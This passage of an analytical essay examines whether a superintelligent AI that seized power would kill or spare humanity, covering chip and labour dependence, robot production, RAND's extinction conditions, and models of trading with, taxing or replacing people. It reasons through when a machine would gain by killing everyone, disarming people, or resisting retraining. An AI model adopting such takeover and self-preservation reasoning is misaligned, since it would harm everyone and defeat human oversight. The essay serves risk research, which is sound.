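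Chips are probably the hardest part to replace. The research group AI Impacts estimates that a GPU, the type of chip that runs most AI, lasts about five to seven years. A machine that ran on ten million GPUs would need roughly 1.7 million new ones every year to stay the same size. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) points out that one company dominates the supply of the most advanced AI chips and another dominates their manufacture. No country could make these chips alone. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) explains that American design firms depend on Asian factories, which depend on foreign equipment and materials, and that the equipment makers depend on specialised components from abroad. Spreading the machine over many data centres would protect it against losing one of them, but every site would still get its chips from the same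 few factories.

Much of the knowledge in those factories exists only in people's heads. Lee thinks that if everyone in the chip industry disappeared and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production, because thousands of people in Taiwan know things like which settings stop a particular machine from going wrong. He suspects that machines already do most of the routine work, and that people are there largely to repair them.

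Cotra guesses that today's AI systems need tens of millions of people to sustain them. That is about 1 per cent of humanity or less, although those workers also need farmers, doctors and lorry drivers. Nobody has counted, and she would like someone to map the whole supply chain and track how the number changes. The number would fall if capable AI needed less hardware, since a program that could run on ordinary laptops would not depend on the newest chips.

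### Killing everyone too early

Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 that losing a conflict with a powerful AI looked at least as deadly as everybody on Earth falling dead in the same second. In *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself* (TAI stands for transformative AI), AI Impacts replies that both sides can lose a conflict. If everyone died at once in a society like today's, power stations would stop, nobody would make new chips, and the AI would soon stop too.

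AI Impacts accepts that a superintelligence might work out how to run everything itself, but argues that it could not be confident of this without practice, and that even perfect robot hands would not be enough. Most people have hands that could do an electrician's job, but few could do it without training. People would probably notice if the machine practised first, because making chips is much harder to hide than intentions are. It might instead persuade or force skilled people to work for it until it had learned their skills. AI Impacts thinks this would be much harder than winning over a small, chosen group, because the workers live all over the world.

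This seems right if the machine has to rehearse in secret, but it may not have to. Cotra (2026) predicts in *Self-sufficient AI* that AI companies, chip factories and equipment makers will race to automate their own work once AI can do it, because that will make production faster and cheaper. A machine could then learn to run a chip factory because the owners had asked it to.

A machine might also not care whether it survives. AI Impacts answers that such a machine would probably have no long-term goals, and so would have less reason to seize resources or kill people. This makes deliberate killing less likely but doesn't rule it out, since some human murderers also kill themselves.

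One commenter complains that the post overlooks obvious ways for an AI to reduce these problems. For example, the machine could switch off 95 per cent of its chips and use them to replace the rest as they failed. If the stored chips did not deteriorate, a stock that would otherwise last six years would last 120, giving the machine over a century to rebuild the chip industry. It would have only a twentieth of its computing power during that time, and it would still need electricity and people or robots to swap the chips.

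A machine with long-term goals would therefore have to weigh two risks: it might fail to keep itself going if it killed everyone now, and people might stop it if it waited. Waiting another year makes sense if that reduces the risk of failure by more than the chance that people stop the machine that year. Suppose the risk of failure starts at 90 per cent and halves every year as robots improve, while people have a 5 per cent chance of stopping the machine each year. The machine would wait four years, until its risk of failure was just under 6 per cent. Another year would reduce that risk by less than three points, which wouldn't justify a further 5 per cent chance of being stopped.

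This calculation assumes that the machine has to choose between killing everyone and leaving people able to stop it. If it could disarm them, it could wait much longer.

### RAND's conditions for extinction

In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American institute known for its work on nuclear strategy, asked whether AI could kill everyone if it tried. They hypothesized that no scenario would show conclusively that it could, and tested this against nuclear war, engineered diseases and climate change. Michael Vermeer, who proposed the project, describes the results in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* in Scientific American.

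The team found no plausible way to cause extinction with the world's roughly 12,000 nuclear warheads, because people are too numerous and widely dispersed. A disease that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually revive the species. A combination of diseases might kill nearly everyone, but AI would still have to reach the communities that isolated themselves. The clearest threat came from gases that warm the planet far more than carbon dioxide does. A few hundred million tonnes of them could make the Earth uninhabitable.

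RAND concluded that an AI would need all of the following to succeed:

- the objective of causing extinction
- control over the physical systems that create the threat, such as chemical plants
- the ability to persuade people to help it and to hide what it was doing
- the ability to keep running without people to maintain it

The last condition matters because no weapon would kill everyone at once. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes a warning from the RAND study that, after enough deaths, the infrastructure AI currently depends on "would almost certainly shut down". The AI would then lose its power supply before it had found all the survivors.

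In *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, the Existential Risk Observatory objects that conquerors rarely need to kill everyone. The Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered in 1940 after German bombs killed 1,150 people in Rotterdam. An AI that gained control in a similar way could then take as long as it liked to exterminate people. This is a strong objection to RAND's emphasis on isolated survivors, since the machine would have time to hunt for them and could keep its maintenance workers alive until last. It would still have to become self-sufficient before it killed those workers.

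The first of RAND's conditions is also doubtful, because a machine could kill everyone as a side effect of its industry. Vermeer writes that none of the scenarios could happen by accident, which is probably true of a secret programme to manufacture greenhouse gases. A machine whose industry killed everyone would still have to be self-sufficient, because otherwise that industry would fail as its human workers died.

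### The robots that exist

Factories around the world had a record five million industrial robots in operation in 2025 and installed more than 600,000 that year, according to the International Federation of Robotics (2026). About two million are in China, the federation reports in *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy* (2026). The world has about one industrial robot for every 720 workers. Most of the robots are arms that stay in one place and repeat the same movements.

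Humanoid robots are far rarer. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, estimate that factories made about 16,000 in 2025 and that production was doubling every six months. At that pace, output in 2026 would be about 64,000. They do not consider the trend reliable, because it starts from a tiny number and most buyers want humanoids for research or marketing rather than useful work.

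Denain and Rivière also ask how quickly production could grow if humanoids suddenly became able to do most manual jobs. If demand surged at the end of 2027, they think factories could clearly make 1.5 to 3 million a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. A new factory takes six to nine months to build in China at best, and two years or more in most Western countries. The scarcest parts are reducers, gears that allow a small, fast motor to lift a heavy limb. Each humanoid needs 20 to 40 of them. Even if no other product used the scarcest types, the world makes enough of them for about 500,000 humanoids a year.

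If each robot does the work of one and a half people, as assumed earlier, replacing every worker on Earth would take about 2.4 billion robots. Even at ten million a year, building them would take 240 years. But to become self-sufficient, the machine would have to replace only the workers who sustain it. If there are 30 million of them, it would need 20 million robots, or two years' production. So the number of robots might matter less than whether they could do the work.

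### How fast robots could build robots

Denain and Rivière assume that people run the factories, and they leave out robots that build other robots. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving, considers an economy that needs no human workers. He argues that an AI able to do every job a person can do remotely could also operate robots. He then uses American input-output tables, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, including how much machinery it takes to produce more steel and how much steel it takes to produce more machinery. Treating robots as one more product, he calculates the fastest rate at which the whole system could copy itself and finds that output could double about every year.

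The present economy grows much more slowly because extra factories would have no workers, so people consume about four-fifths of what they produce. An automated economy could reinvest far more. If it grew by 100 per cent a year when it reinvested everything, it would grow by about 50 per cent when it reinvested half, and would double in roughly 20 months, which is also Binder's figure. Growth would start more slowly because hardly any of the robots exist yet. Binder expects electricity generation to take about four years to double and another two to double again.

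Binder thinks a few jobs that machines couldn't do would hardly slow this growth. If people still had to do one task in 20, those freed from the other 19 could help with it, and production could grow 20-fold before workers ran short. This is a good reply to people who expect such tasks to hold back the whole economy. But it also means that an economy can grow explosively without being self-sufficient. An economy 20 times the size of ours that still needed people for one essential task could collapse if everyone died.

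Lee expects this kind of economy to last a long time. He thinks companies will use cheap, specialised robots for 95 to 99 per cent of a job and hire people to carry parts, unload self-driving lorries and repair whatever breaks. He puts the chance of self-sufficiency within 20 years at less than 10 per cent, and the chance that it never happens at 10 to 20 per cent.

| Forecast | Main assumptions | Result |
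|---|---|---|
| Denain and Rivière | Demand surges at the end of 2027, and people still run the factories | Plausibly 5 to 10 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030 |
| Binder | AI does all cognitive work and can run robots, with no new technology | Output doubles about every year, after a slower start |
| Cotra | AI improves greatly, and companies automate the whole supply chain | Self-sufficiency more likely than not within ten years |
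| Lee | Robots stay costly to repair, and the last tasks resist automation | Self-sufficiency in about 50 years, as a median |

Cotra and Lee disagree partly about what limits robots today. Cotra thinks software is the bigger problem, so better AI could make existing designs useful. Lee is more worried about hands and repairs. A human hand has many touch sensors and heals after a cut, while a robot whose elbow motor fails every week would cost too much to maintain. He also saw delivery robots working well on a university campus six years earlier, and they seemed about to spread everywhere, but they still haven't. He accepts, though, that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most jobs, perhaps after people had fitted machines with bigger knobs.

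They also disagree about the unwritten knowledge in chip factories. Cotra expects companies to train AI on it because automating the work would be profitable. If they hadn't, an AI might still learn a new task by trial and error, doing it badly at first. That would be safer if it had spare chips in storage than if it were about to lose power.

A superintelligence might not need ordinary robots to become self-sufficient. Cotra suggests that it could direct laboratory research to produce tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Similarly, a commenter on *The Industrial Explosion*, an essay from the research group Forethought, suggests that creatures like fruit flies might be a fast way to grow larger biological robots, because fruit flies can double their total mass every one to three days and need no worldwide supply chain. Nobody knows how to build such machines. If a superintelligence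 worked out how, it could stop depending on people much sooner than one would expect from counting robots.

### What dependence proves

The machine could take control even while it needed to keep its workers alive. Cotra thinks AI systems could hold power securely while people still did essential physical work. She and Lee discuss a society in which an AI makes all the major decisions and people wear cameras and earpieces so that it can tell them exactly what to do. Lee thinks this could be possible a decade or more before robots could replace those people, though he hopes they wouldn't put up with it.

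People's bargaining power depends on how many of them the machine needs. If it needs tens of millions of workers all over the world, it has to secure the cooperation of many people who could refuse. Cotra points out that once it needs only thousands or hundreds, a small number of willing or coerced people would be enough. Its need for labour would then protect almost nobody else, possibly years before it became self-sufficient.

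The machine would also have a reason to end its dependence on people, even at considerable expense, because they could strike. Similarly, a country may build its own power stations even when a hostile neighbour sells electricity more cheaply, because the neighbour could cut off the supply. Suppose the machine's output is worth $100 trillion a year, and workers have a 2 per cent chance each year of halting it. Even if a stoppage cost only one year's output, the expected loss would be $2 trillion a year, enough to buy nearly 17 million robots at $120,000 each. The comparison of hourly costs in the previous section leaves out the risk of a strike, so it understates the machine's reason to replace people.

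People may themselves build the robots that a machine would need to replace human workers. RAND warns that millions of robots in ordinary use could be "a software update away" from serving hostile AI. If the machine waited for companies to buy robots for their warehouses and factories, it would have to take control of the robots but not pay for them.

### Keeping people after the machine no longer needs them

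The backup argument that Vinge is reported to have made would still apply to a self-sufficient machine. The number of people the machine would keep depends on how long it could wait for them to rebuild its technology. If 5,000 people survived and their population grew by 1 per cent a year, they would need more than 900 years to reach 50 million, roughly the number Cotra thinks it takes to sustain AI now. They would also have to rediscover much of what chip workers know. A machine with plans for the next million years might accept that delay, but one that wanted to be running again within a decade would have to maintain a large human industry at all times.

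*Living with AGI* predicts that the machine would keep only as many human caretakers as it could condition and control. Even these few could be a threat, because the skills needed to rebuild the machine would also let them build another superintelligence with different goals. The original machine could not supervise them while it needed rebuilding.

Another argument is that the machine might destroy people, later find a use for them, and then have to spend more on recreating them than it would have spent on keeping them. *An appeal to AI superintelligence* objects that nobody has supported this with figures. Keeping people is worthwhile on this basis if

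*C* × *T* < *p* × *R*

where *C* is the yearly cost of keeping them, *T* is the number of years before a use appears or the machine stops waiting, *p* is the chance that one does appear, and *R* is the cost of recreating them. At $10 a day each, eight billion people would cost $29 trillion a year. If there were a 1 per cent chance of finding a use for them within a century, recreating them would have to cost more than $290,000 trillion, which is over 2,000 times what the world economy produces in a year.

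For 10,000 people, the same calculation gives about $365 billion. That seems a plausible price for bringing back an extinct species, especially one whose children need years of care from adults who can talk. It is less plausible that the machine would later need billions of people quickly, since a small group could grow by having children. *An appeal to AI superintelligence* says that a few thousand three-toed sloths would likewise be enough to conserve the species.

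## Whether it would gain more by trading with people or taxing them than by replacing them

A machine that no longer needed people might still profit from them. It could buy what they made, or let them work for themselves and tax their output. Economists have argued since the early nineteenth century that even a very able producer gains by trading with a much less able one, and several writers have applied this argument to superintelligence.

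### Comparative advantage

Suppose the machine can either produce 100 designs or do 20 repairs in a day with the chips and robots it has, and a person can either produce one design or do two repairs. The machine is better at both, but it gives up five designs for every repair it does, while the person gives up only half a design. She therefore has a comparative advantage in repairs. If she does two repairs and the machine gives her three designs for each, she ends up with six designs instead of the one she could have made herself. The machine gives up six designs instead of the ten it would have lost by doing the repairs itself. Both would gain at any exchange rate between half a design and five designs per repair.

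*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026), by a law professor and a philosopher, gives the example of Alice, a tax lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour. She could do her own tax return in half an hour, but she would lose $500 of work, so she pays an accountant $300 to do it, even though the accountant takes an hour. Salib and Goldstein think a superintelligence could be in the same position. They imagine one that wants only to find prime numbers, which never run out. Any computing power it used to steer a maintenance robot would be lost to the search for primes, so it might hire people to look after its servers and give them something useful in return, such as the formula for a vaccine. The better it became at finding primes, the more primes it would miss by doing its own maintenance.

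But people might not be able to live on what such a machine would pay. In the example with repairs, it would never give more than ten designs for a day's work, because it would lose only ten by doing the work itself. Ten designs are a tenth of its daily output, so if the chips and robots needed for another day's output cost $50, a day of human repairs would be worth at most $5 to it. A person who needed $10 a day would starve, even though $5 is better than nothing and both sides gain from the deal. An article on Econlib, an economics website, points out that comparative advantage does not determine how the two sides divide the gains.

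Alice has to hire someone because her time is limited. A machine can copy itself, so Salib and Goldstein expect chips or energy to limit it instead. People have an advantage if the machine is short of chips, because they don't need chips to live, but not if it is short of energy, because keeping them alive uses energy. Salib and Goldstein accept that a machine short of energy would do best to seize the world's power supply and let people "starve in the dark". They add that a very capable machine might solve the shortage, for example by building fusion reactors. But it could presumably also build chip factories, and enough new chips would make it short of energy again.

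Economists who model this disagree about wages. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) describes an economy in which computers can do all valuable work. Wages there approach the value of the computing power needed to reproduce people's work, and labour's share of total income falls towards zero. Wages could still be good if total income is vast. Fortune (2026) quotes Restrepo's finding that average wages are higher than before if computing power and human skill are the only scarce resources. That condition leaves out land and energy, which people need for food and warmth and machines need for power.

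*AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (Barnett, 2025) accepts that two centuries of automation have raised average wages, but thinks AI that could replace workers at every task might break the pattern. A later essay, *Life after work* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025), still expects wages to collapse, but predicts that most people will be much better off because they also have income from investments. They would be better off only while whoever controlled the economy respected their ownership, which a superintelligence able to take the investments would not have to do.

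### Ants and horses

*We Don't Trade With Ants* (Grace, 2023) argues that ants could do useful work for us that we can't get by force, such as clearing blocked pipes, cleaning the outsides of tall buildings and chasing other insects off crops. This matters because people often cite our not trading with ants as a reason to doubt that a superintelligence would trade with us. A million ants eat about two kilograms of food a day, which would cost around $3 in sugar. Grace guesses that for $5 a day they could clean the floor of a small cafeteria, while human cleaners in the United States charge about $35 an hour.

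Grace thinks we don't hire ants because we can't talk to them. Most householders would put out a plate of honey if the ants in their kitchen would move to the garden, but they can't make the offer. A superintelligence could make offers to us. She also says that even an unskilled creature can be worth trading with if it understands a request to get out of the way. This seems right, although the machine would trade only if that took fewer resources than removing people by force.

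Grace concedes that the ant comparison is also too favorable to people in another way. Ants can do many things that we can't, but a machine might eventually do everything we do, and we would then be less useful to it than ants could be to us. Explaining a job to people might also take more effort than their work would save. In episode 44 of the AI safety podcast AXRP (2025), the host, Daniel Filan, imagines server racks so finely tuned that explaining how to sweep them would take longer than sweeping them. His guest, Salib, agrees that this effort can prevent trade, and that if far more people wanted work than the machine needed, pay could fall to almost nothing and everybody would die.

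Working horses show what can happen to a useful creature that does understand instructions. Their owners fed and stabled them in return for work. Suppose a horse's hauling was worth $8 a day and its keep cost $5. If a lorry could do the same hauling for $3, the horse's work would be worth no more than $3, and its owner would lose at least $2 every day he kept it. He would have reason to replace the horse even if it had a comparative advantage over a lorry with something more valuable to carry, because he could buy a second lorry and grow wheat where he used to grow hay.

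Unlike the horses that lorries replaced, people can learn a new trade, buy shares in the company replacing them or go on strike. But shares protect people only while the machine respects property rights, and strikes help only while it needs their work.

### Sanctions and rival machines

The theory of comparative advantage compares trading with leaving each other alone. A superintelligence could also rob people, and in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, Thompson (2026), an economist at the University of Mississippi, asks when it would choose not to. His machine gives no weight to human welfare. It wants to make paperclips, which requires zinc that people own. He considers four cases, most of which leave people weaker than the case before.

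At first, governments can still punish the machine by fining it, limiting its electricity or cutting off its internet access. It would rather steal than pay, so it trades only if it believes people will punish it for stealing. They will do so only if punishing it harms them less than letting the theft go. A machine that understood this could steal in amounts too small to be worth punishing. Thompson compares this to societies tolerating some crime because stopping all of it would cost too much. But his machine moves only once, and people who expected many small thefts would have more reason to punish the first.

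In the second case, no government can punish the machine, but other machines are just as strong. Each can rob the people in its own area but not its rivals. If one takes everything, people move what they can to the area of a machine that takes less, and never come back. A machine that wants zinc next year may therefore take only a little and leave people enough to make them stay. Thompson calls this a "market for theft".

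Such a market needs borders, and machines that share the internet may not have any. People could move their savings from one machine to another in seconds, but they couldn't move a farm or a mine. The market also needs a rival machine that takes less and wants people to come, which might be hard to find among machines that didn't need human labour. Thompson acknowledges that the machines might collude.

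### A single ruler

In the third case, one machine rules everybody, and people can neither punish it nor leave. Thompson borrows the economist Mancur Olson's argument about dictators. A ruler that expects to stay in power has an encompassing interest, a stake in what its subjects will produce in future. If it takes everything this year, they will have neither the means nor much reason to produce anything next year.

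Let *S* be what the machine gets by taking everything once, *T* what it gets each year from a tax that leaves people able and willing to work, and *s* what it can still take each year after ruining them. The machine values a gain next year at *d* times the same gain today, where *d* is a number between 0 and 1. If *d* is 0.9, a gain in two years is worth 0.81 times as much as the same gain today.

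Taxing for ever is then worth *T*/(1 − *d*). Taking everything is worth *S* now plus *s* in every later year, or *S* + *ds*/(1 − *d*). Taxing is at least as good when

*d*(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*

The right-hand side is what the machine gives up this year by taxing instead of taking everything. The left-hand side is *d*, the weight it gives to next year, multiplied by how far its yearly take would fall after the first year if it took everything. Suppose *S* is 100, *T* is 30 and *s* is 5. Taxing wins if *d* is at least 70/95, or about 0.74. If *d* is 0.9, taxing is worth 300 and taking everything is worth 145. If *d* is 0.5, the values are 60 and 105. Thompson gets the same inequality for rival machines, where *s* is what a machine can still take after people have fled.

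Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient because a digital mind has no natural lifespan and most of its existence lies ahead of it. But *d* also depends on how likely the machine thinks it is to keep power. If it valued every year equally but saw a 30 per cent chance each year of losing power to a rival, its *d* would be 0.7, and it would take everything. Some researchers have suggested building AI systems that care only about the near future, so that they have less reason to seek power or resist being switched off. Thompson warns that this could backfire, because a powerful machine with a low *d* would rob people.

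He also thinks the machine might limit its own power to tax, as some kings did to encourage investment. If people produced 100 under a 30 per cent tax that they feared would rise, but 130 when they trusted the machine never to take more than 25 per cent, the promise would increase its yearly revenue from 30 to 32.5.

### When people's land is worth more than their taxes

In Thompson's model, a machine that ruins people gets only the little it can still take from them afterwards. This omits an important gain, because a real machine would also have their land, mines and power stations, and could use these to run machines of its own. It can't do that while it leaves those resources to the people it taxes.

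This can be added to the model by replacing *s* with *R*, the yearly return from using the seized resources for machines. The addition is not part of Thompson's paper. Taking everything is now worth *S* + *dR*/(1 − *d*), and taxing is at least as good only when

*d* ≥ (*S* − *T*)/(*S* − *R*)

With *S* at 100 and *T* at 30, as before, the machine has to be more patient as *R* rises:

| Yearly return from machines (*R*) | Lowest *d* at which taxing wins |
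|---|---|
| 5 | 0.74 |
| 10 | 0.78 |
| 20 | 0.875 |
| 25 | 0.93 |
| 30 or more | none |

If *R* is greater than *T*, replacing people is the better choice for the machine, however patient it is, because taking everything yields more in the first year and in every later year.

Patience then increases the ruler's gain from replacing people instead of taxing them. If *R* is 40 and *d* is 0.5, replacing people is worth 140 and taxing them 60, a difference of 80. If *d* is 0.95, the values are 860 and 600, a difference of 260. Thompson concludes that the worst outcome occurs only when people have no sanctions and no way out and their ruler is short-sighted, but with *R* in the model, a far-sighted ruler can be just as dangerous.

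*R* would be close to zero while machines needed people to run the mines and power stations, and it would rise as robots became cheaper and more capable. A machine with a *d* of 0.95 would do best to tax people until *R* reached about 26, and then replace them. Many years of mild taxation would therefore be poor evidence that the taxation would continue forever.

*T* is also limited, because the machine can take only what people produce beyond what they need to live on. Giving people better tools and medicine might raise *T*, but the machine could use those tools too, so *R* would probably also rise.

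Thompson thinks people would be worth taxing because of comparative advantage. He argues that a superintelligence would leave zinc mining to people because it would have better uses for its processing power, such as engineering on the scale of star systems. This supports the idea that their labour would be worth something to it. But to gain more by taxing people than by replacing them, the machine would also have to value their labour more than whatever else it could do with the land and energy that support them.

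His model also treats humanity as a single player with a single output. Under it, as under the cost-of-maintenance argument, the machine has no reason to support people who can't work, except perhaps to keep their relatives' goodwill.

### Paying in advance

In Thompson's last case, the machine has only one chance to take anything, perhaps because many machines have insecure claims to the same zinc, so it has no future income to protect. Thompson adapts economist Peter Leeson's study of trade with bandits in precolonial west central Africa. People who expected robbers to take any surplus could choose not to produce one, so a robber who wanted goods had to pay for them in advance.

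The machine likewise cannot steal zinc that nobody has mined. If people mine only enough for themselves, it can steal that small amount, ignore them, or pay now for zinc to be delivered later. Suppose the zinc is worth 50 to the machine when it arrives, and ignoring people and doing something else is worth 40. The machine will pay in advance if it values a later delivery at least four-fifths as much as an immediate one. People have a reason to deliver, because otherwise the machine would take what little they had.

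The threat to stop producing a surplus works best if nearly all eight billion people join in, but any group that gave in might hope for better treatment. The machine in this model also has no way to force people to work, as real conquerors usually have. Most importantly, Thompson assumes that the machine gains less by stealing from people who have almost nothing than by ignoring them. That is plausible if it can take only their zinc. If it can take the ground they live on, stealing may be the best of its three choices, however little they produce.

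### Slavery and bribes

Thompson's conclusion considers two further possibilities. One is enslavement, which he regards as a version of the case with a single ruler. The machine would be a "rational slave-owner" that fed and educated its slaves and gave them medical care as long as this increased what it got from them in the long run. He thinks its self-interest would protect them from gratuitous cruelty. But it wouldn't protect them from cruelty that benefited the machine, or protect them at all once the machine could gain more by using their food and land for something else. Neither possibility involves a machine that wants people's land and minerals but not the people.

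The other is a machine that supplies all its own needs and has no interest in what people own, but whose pollution harms them. Thompson suggests that people could bribe it to pollute less, if they could define and enforce the terms cheaply enough. The greater the harm, he notes, the more they would be willing to pay. But they would need to offer something it wanted, and that would be hardest with such a machine.

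### Legal rights for AI

Salib and Goldstein want to make cooperation worthwhile before any machine is strong enough to rule. At present an AI system is its maker's property. If a company has an AI that shares 40 per cent of the company's goals and could have one that shares 80 per cent, it will want to switch off or retrain the AI it has. That AI then has a reason to resist, which gives people a reason to strike sooner.

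In their model, each side gets 1,000 if both attack. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. If neither attacks, they share 6,000, but either could get more by attacking alone. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides fight although both would be better off at peace.

Salib and Goldstein's solution is to let AI systems make contracts, own property and sue anyone who harms them, as companies can. An AI and a person couldn't rely on a contract not to destroy each other, because whichever one was destroyed couldn't sue. But they could make many small deals, such as trading computing time for a new medicine. Salib and Goldstein suppose that each deal is worth 3 to each side. After 1,667 deals, each side would have gained more than the 5,000 it could have won by a surprise attack. They would not give AI systems a right to copy themselves freely or increase their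 own abilities, so a machine that had already spread across the internet would be outside their terms from the start.

They describe the numbers as schematic and leave out how much weight each side gives the future, writing that including it would generally just mean that peace took more deals to pay off. That isn't quite right, because if each deal is worth a fixed percentage less than the one before, even an endless series adds up to a limited amount. The total exceeds 5,000 only if each deal counts for more than 99.94 per cent as much as the previous one. With a deal every day, that requires a yearly *d* of about 0.80, which a patient machine could meet. With one deal a year, almost nobody would be patient enough.

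The main objection to the proposal is that the machine may stop gaining anything from trade. Salib and Goldstein agree that their scheme would then fail, because AI systems would do better to seize what people own. Comparative advantage gives them some hope that this point would come much later than most people expect, or never. However, Salib accepted in the podcast interview that expecting trade to end could cause a war before it did. If both sides could predict that trade would soon stop being worthwhile, they would expect a war then, and each would have a reason to attack first. An end two million years away might not affect what they did now, but he said that both have to believe the trade might continue indefinitely. Filan asked whether people should therefore avoid looking into the question. Salib thought it was probably better to know, because people could use the law to try to steer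 events, for example by making an AI's rights conditional on rules that slow down AI progress.

Rights could also help an AI grow rich enough to win a war that it would have lost earlier. Salib and Goldstein reply that without rights the war would come almost at once, so at worst rights would delay it. They admit that people might have some chance in the early war but would have none in the later one. They would bar AI systems from spending their wealth on becoming more dangerous.

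Guive Assadi, who works at the AI company Mechanize, thinks property rights could protect people even if nobody needed their labour. In episode 48 of the podcast AXRP (2026), he points out that property in Alaska is worth about a trillion dollars, and that the other 49 states could change the constitution and take it. He thinks they don't because everyone else would fear being next and would have less reason to work or invest. Similarly, weaker AI systems might oppose robbing people because stronger ones would one day make them obsolete too. If he is right, people could live off their investments, as Barnett and colleagues hope.

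Filan doubts that AI systems would see themselves in people's position. They might cut off only those who produced nothing, and unlike people, they might be able to upgrade themselves to stay useful. Assadi answers that people might be upgraded too, perhaps as digital copies of their brains. Assadi's argument depends on there being many AI systems of different abilities, each worried about the more capable ones. A single superintelligence would have no stronger machine to fear unless it expected to build one.

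## What it would cost to leave humanity alone

Suppose people have nothing the machine wants to buy, and it doesn't respect their property. Whether they survive then depends on how much it would have to give up to spare them, and on whether it has any reason to give up even that much.

### Light, food and heat

Earth intercepts only about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need about 800 gigawatts. Yudkowsky and Soares give these figures in *To a powerful AI, wouldn't preserving humans be a negligible expense?* and agree that a machine able to harvest stars would hardly notice the loss of this energy.

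But 800 gigawatts is only the energy people's bodies use, and people can't live on electricity. The 2,000 square metres of cropland that grow each person's food receive about 360 kilowatts of sunlight, averaged over day and night, which is 3,600 times what that person's body uses. The crops also need rain and mild weather, which depend on sunlight falling on oceans and forests. To keep the climate as it is, the machine would have to leave people nearly all of Earth's sunlight, or about 200,000 times the energy their bodies need.

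The machine could spare people and give up less by moving them into shelters and growing their food under lamps. If 2 per cent of the electricity became energy in food, each person would need 5 kilowatts. Feeding everyone would take 40 terawatts, which is about twice what humanity uses now but one part in 4,000 of Earth's sunlight. The machine could then use the rest of the planet for anything, while people survived in captivity.

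If people stayed outdoors, the machine would also have to keep its waste heat from overheating the planet. Releasing heat at about 80 times the rate at which humans now use energy would warm the surface by 1 °C, even without feedbacks such as melting ice. An industry that started at the present rate of human energy use and doubled every year would reach that level in a little over six years, and would then have to stop growing or move into space.

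The main drawback of sparing people is therefore probably delay. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt estimates that keeping people alive would probably slow a machine's expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. In the comments on the LessWrong copy, he explains that the month is for moving people into shelters. Leaving Earth undamaged and growing in space instead would take longer, though probably less than a year and at most about three.

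A machine that wants to spread through space permanently loses access to galaxies while it waits. A probe that left today at nearly the speed of light could eventually reach galaxies that are now up to about 16 billion light years away. That limit shrinks by about one light year every year, so a year's delay loses roughly one part in five billion of the space within reach. That share is small, but the region contains something like 20 billion galaxies, so the machine would lose about four of them. A machine that stayed in the solar system would lose a similar share of its remaining time by waiting a year, since the Sun has about five billion years left. Greenblatt likewise thinks that preserving Earth would probably take less than a billionth of what the machine could eventually have.

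### Machines that leave for space

Some people expect no conflict because machines and people need different things. Machines don't eat or breathe, and air and water corrode them. In space they would have constant sunlight and metal from asteroids. On this view, a superintelligence would leave Earth because space would suit it better.

The machine wouldn't need food or air, but it would use energy, land, metals and fresh water, as people do. It would also start on Earth, where everything it needs for its first factories is close at hand. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that it could use the oceans to cool its computers and turn the planet's matter into probes. It would get into space sooner if it didn't have to limit the damage.

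Even a machine that left Earth would have a reason to use the Sun. *On eating the sun*, a LessWrong post, notes that the Sun contains the vast majority of the mass within four light years, and the next star is slightly farther away. The machine could build a Dyson sphere, a shell or swarm of solar collectors that surrounds a star and captures most of its light. People would then need the machine to leave a gap so that sunlight could reach Earth.

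Collectors inside Earth's orbit would circle the Sun faster than Earth does, so a fixed gap left for Earth's sunlight would soon drift out of line. Each collector might have to turn edge-on as it passed between Earth and the Sun. The gap would also have to be much wider than Earth, because the Sun is much wider than Earth. Halfway to the Sun, the gap would need to be about 700,000 kilometres across, and it would let out about one part in 180,000 of the Sun's light unless collectors farther out caught the light that missed Earth.

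The collectors would also give off heat. A complete shell just outside Earth's orbit would settle at about 120 °C, and Earth, inside it, would get at least that hot. A superintelligence could presumably solve these problems, but it would have to want to.

If the machines left, AI companies would still be there to build more. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky (2024) imagines an AI that escapes to the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothers nobody. OpenAI would call that a failure and build another AI. Even if most superintelligences preferred to leave people alone, companies would keep building until they got one that stayed and did ambitious things. He adds that a lazy AI might build an energetic one to do its work.

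### A small expense still needs a reason

Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligence would spare humanity, however few resources that took, only if it cared about the result more than about anything else it could do with those resources. They compare this to keeping a pile of forty-one stones in the house. Most people could do it at almost no expense, but few do because they have no reason to.

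Yudkowsky makes the same point with the fortune of Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods magnate, who had about $170 billion when Yudkowsky was writing. Earth's share of the Sun's light is equivalent to $77 of that fortune. Arnault could easily send you $77, but you shouldn't expect him to. Even if he spent his whole fortune on random things at $77 each, he could pay for only about 2.2 billion of them, far fewer than the number available. On the same scale, the 800 gigawatts for people's bodies would cost him about a thirtieth of a cent.

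This is a good answer to anyone who thinks people are safe simply because the solar system is large. It doesn't show that the machine would have no reason to spare them, and Yudkowsky says his comparison isn't meant to show that. People also differ from the stones in a way that may matter, since they are the main subject of the human writing that AI systems learn from.

### Caring very slightly

In reply to Soares, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano agreed that a completely indifferent superintelligence could kill everyone, but argued that it might well care about people slightly. He guessed that killing people would gain it between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources. A trillionth of humanity's yearly output is about $100, and people collectively spend far more than that on protecting wild places and on honouring gods that many of them don't believe in.

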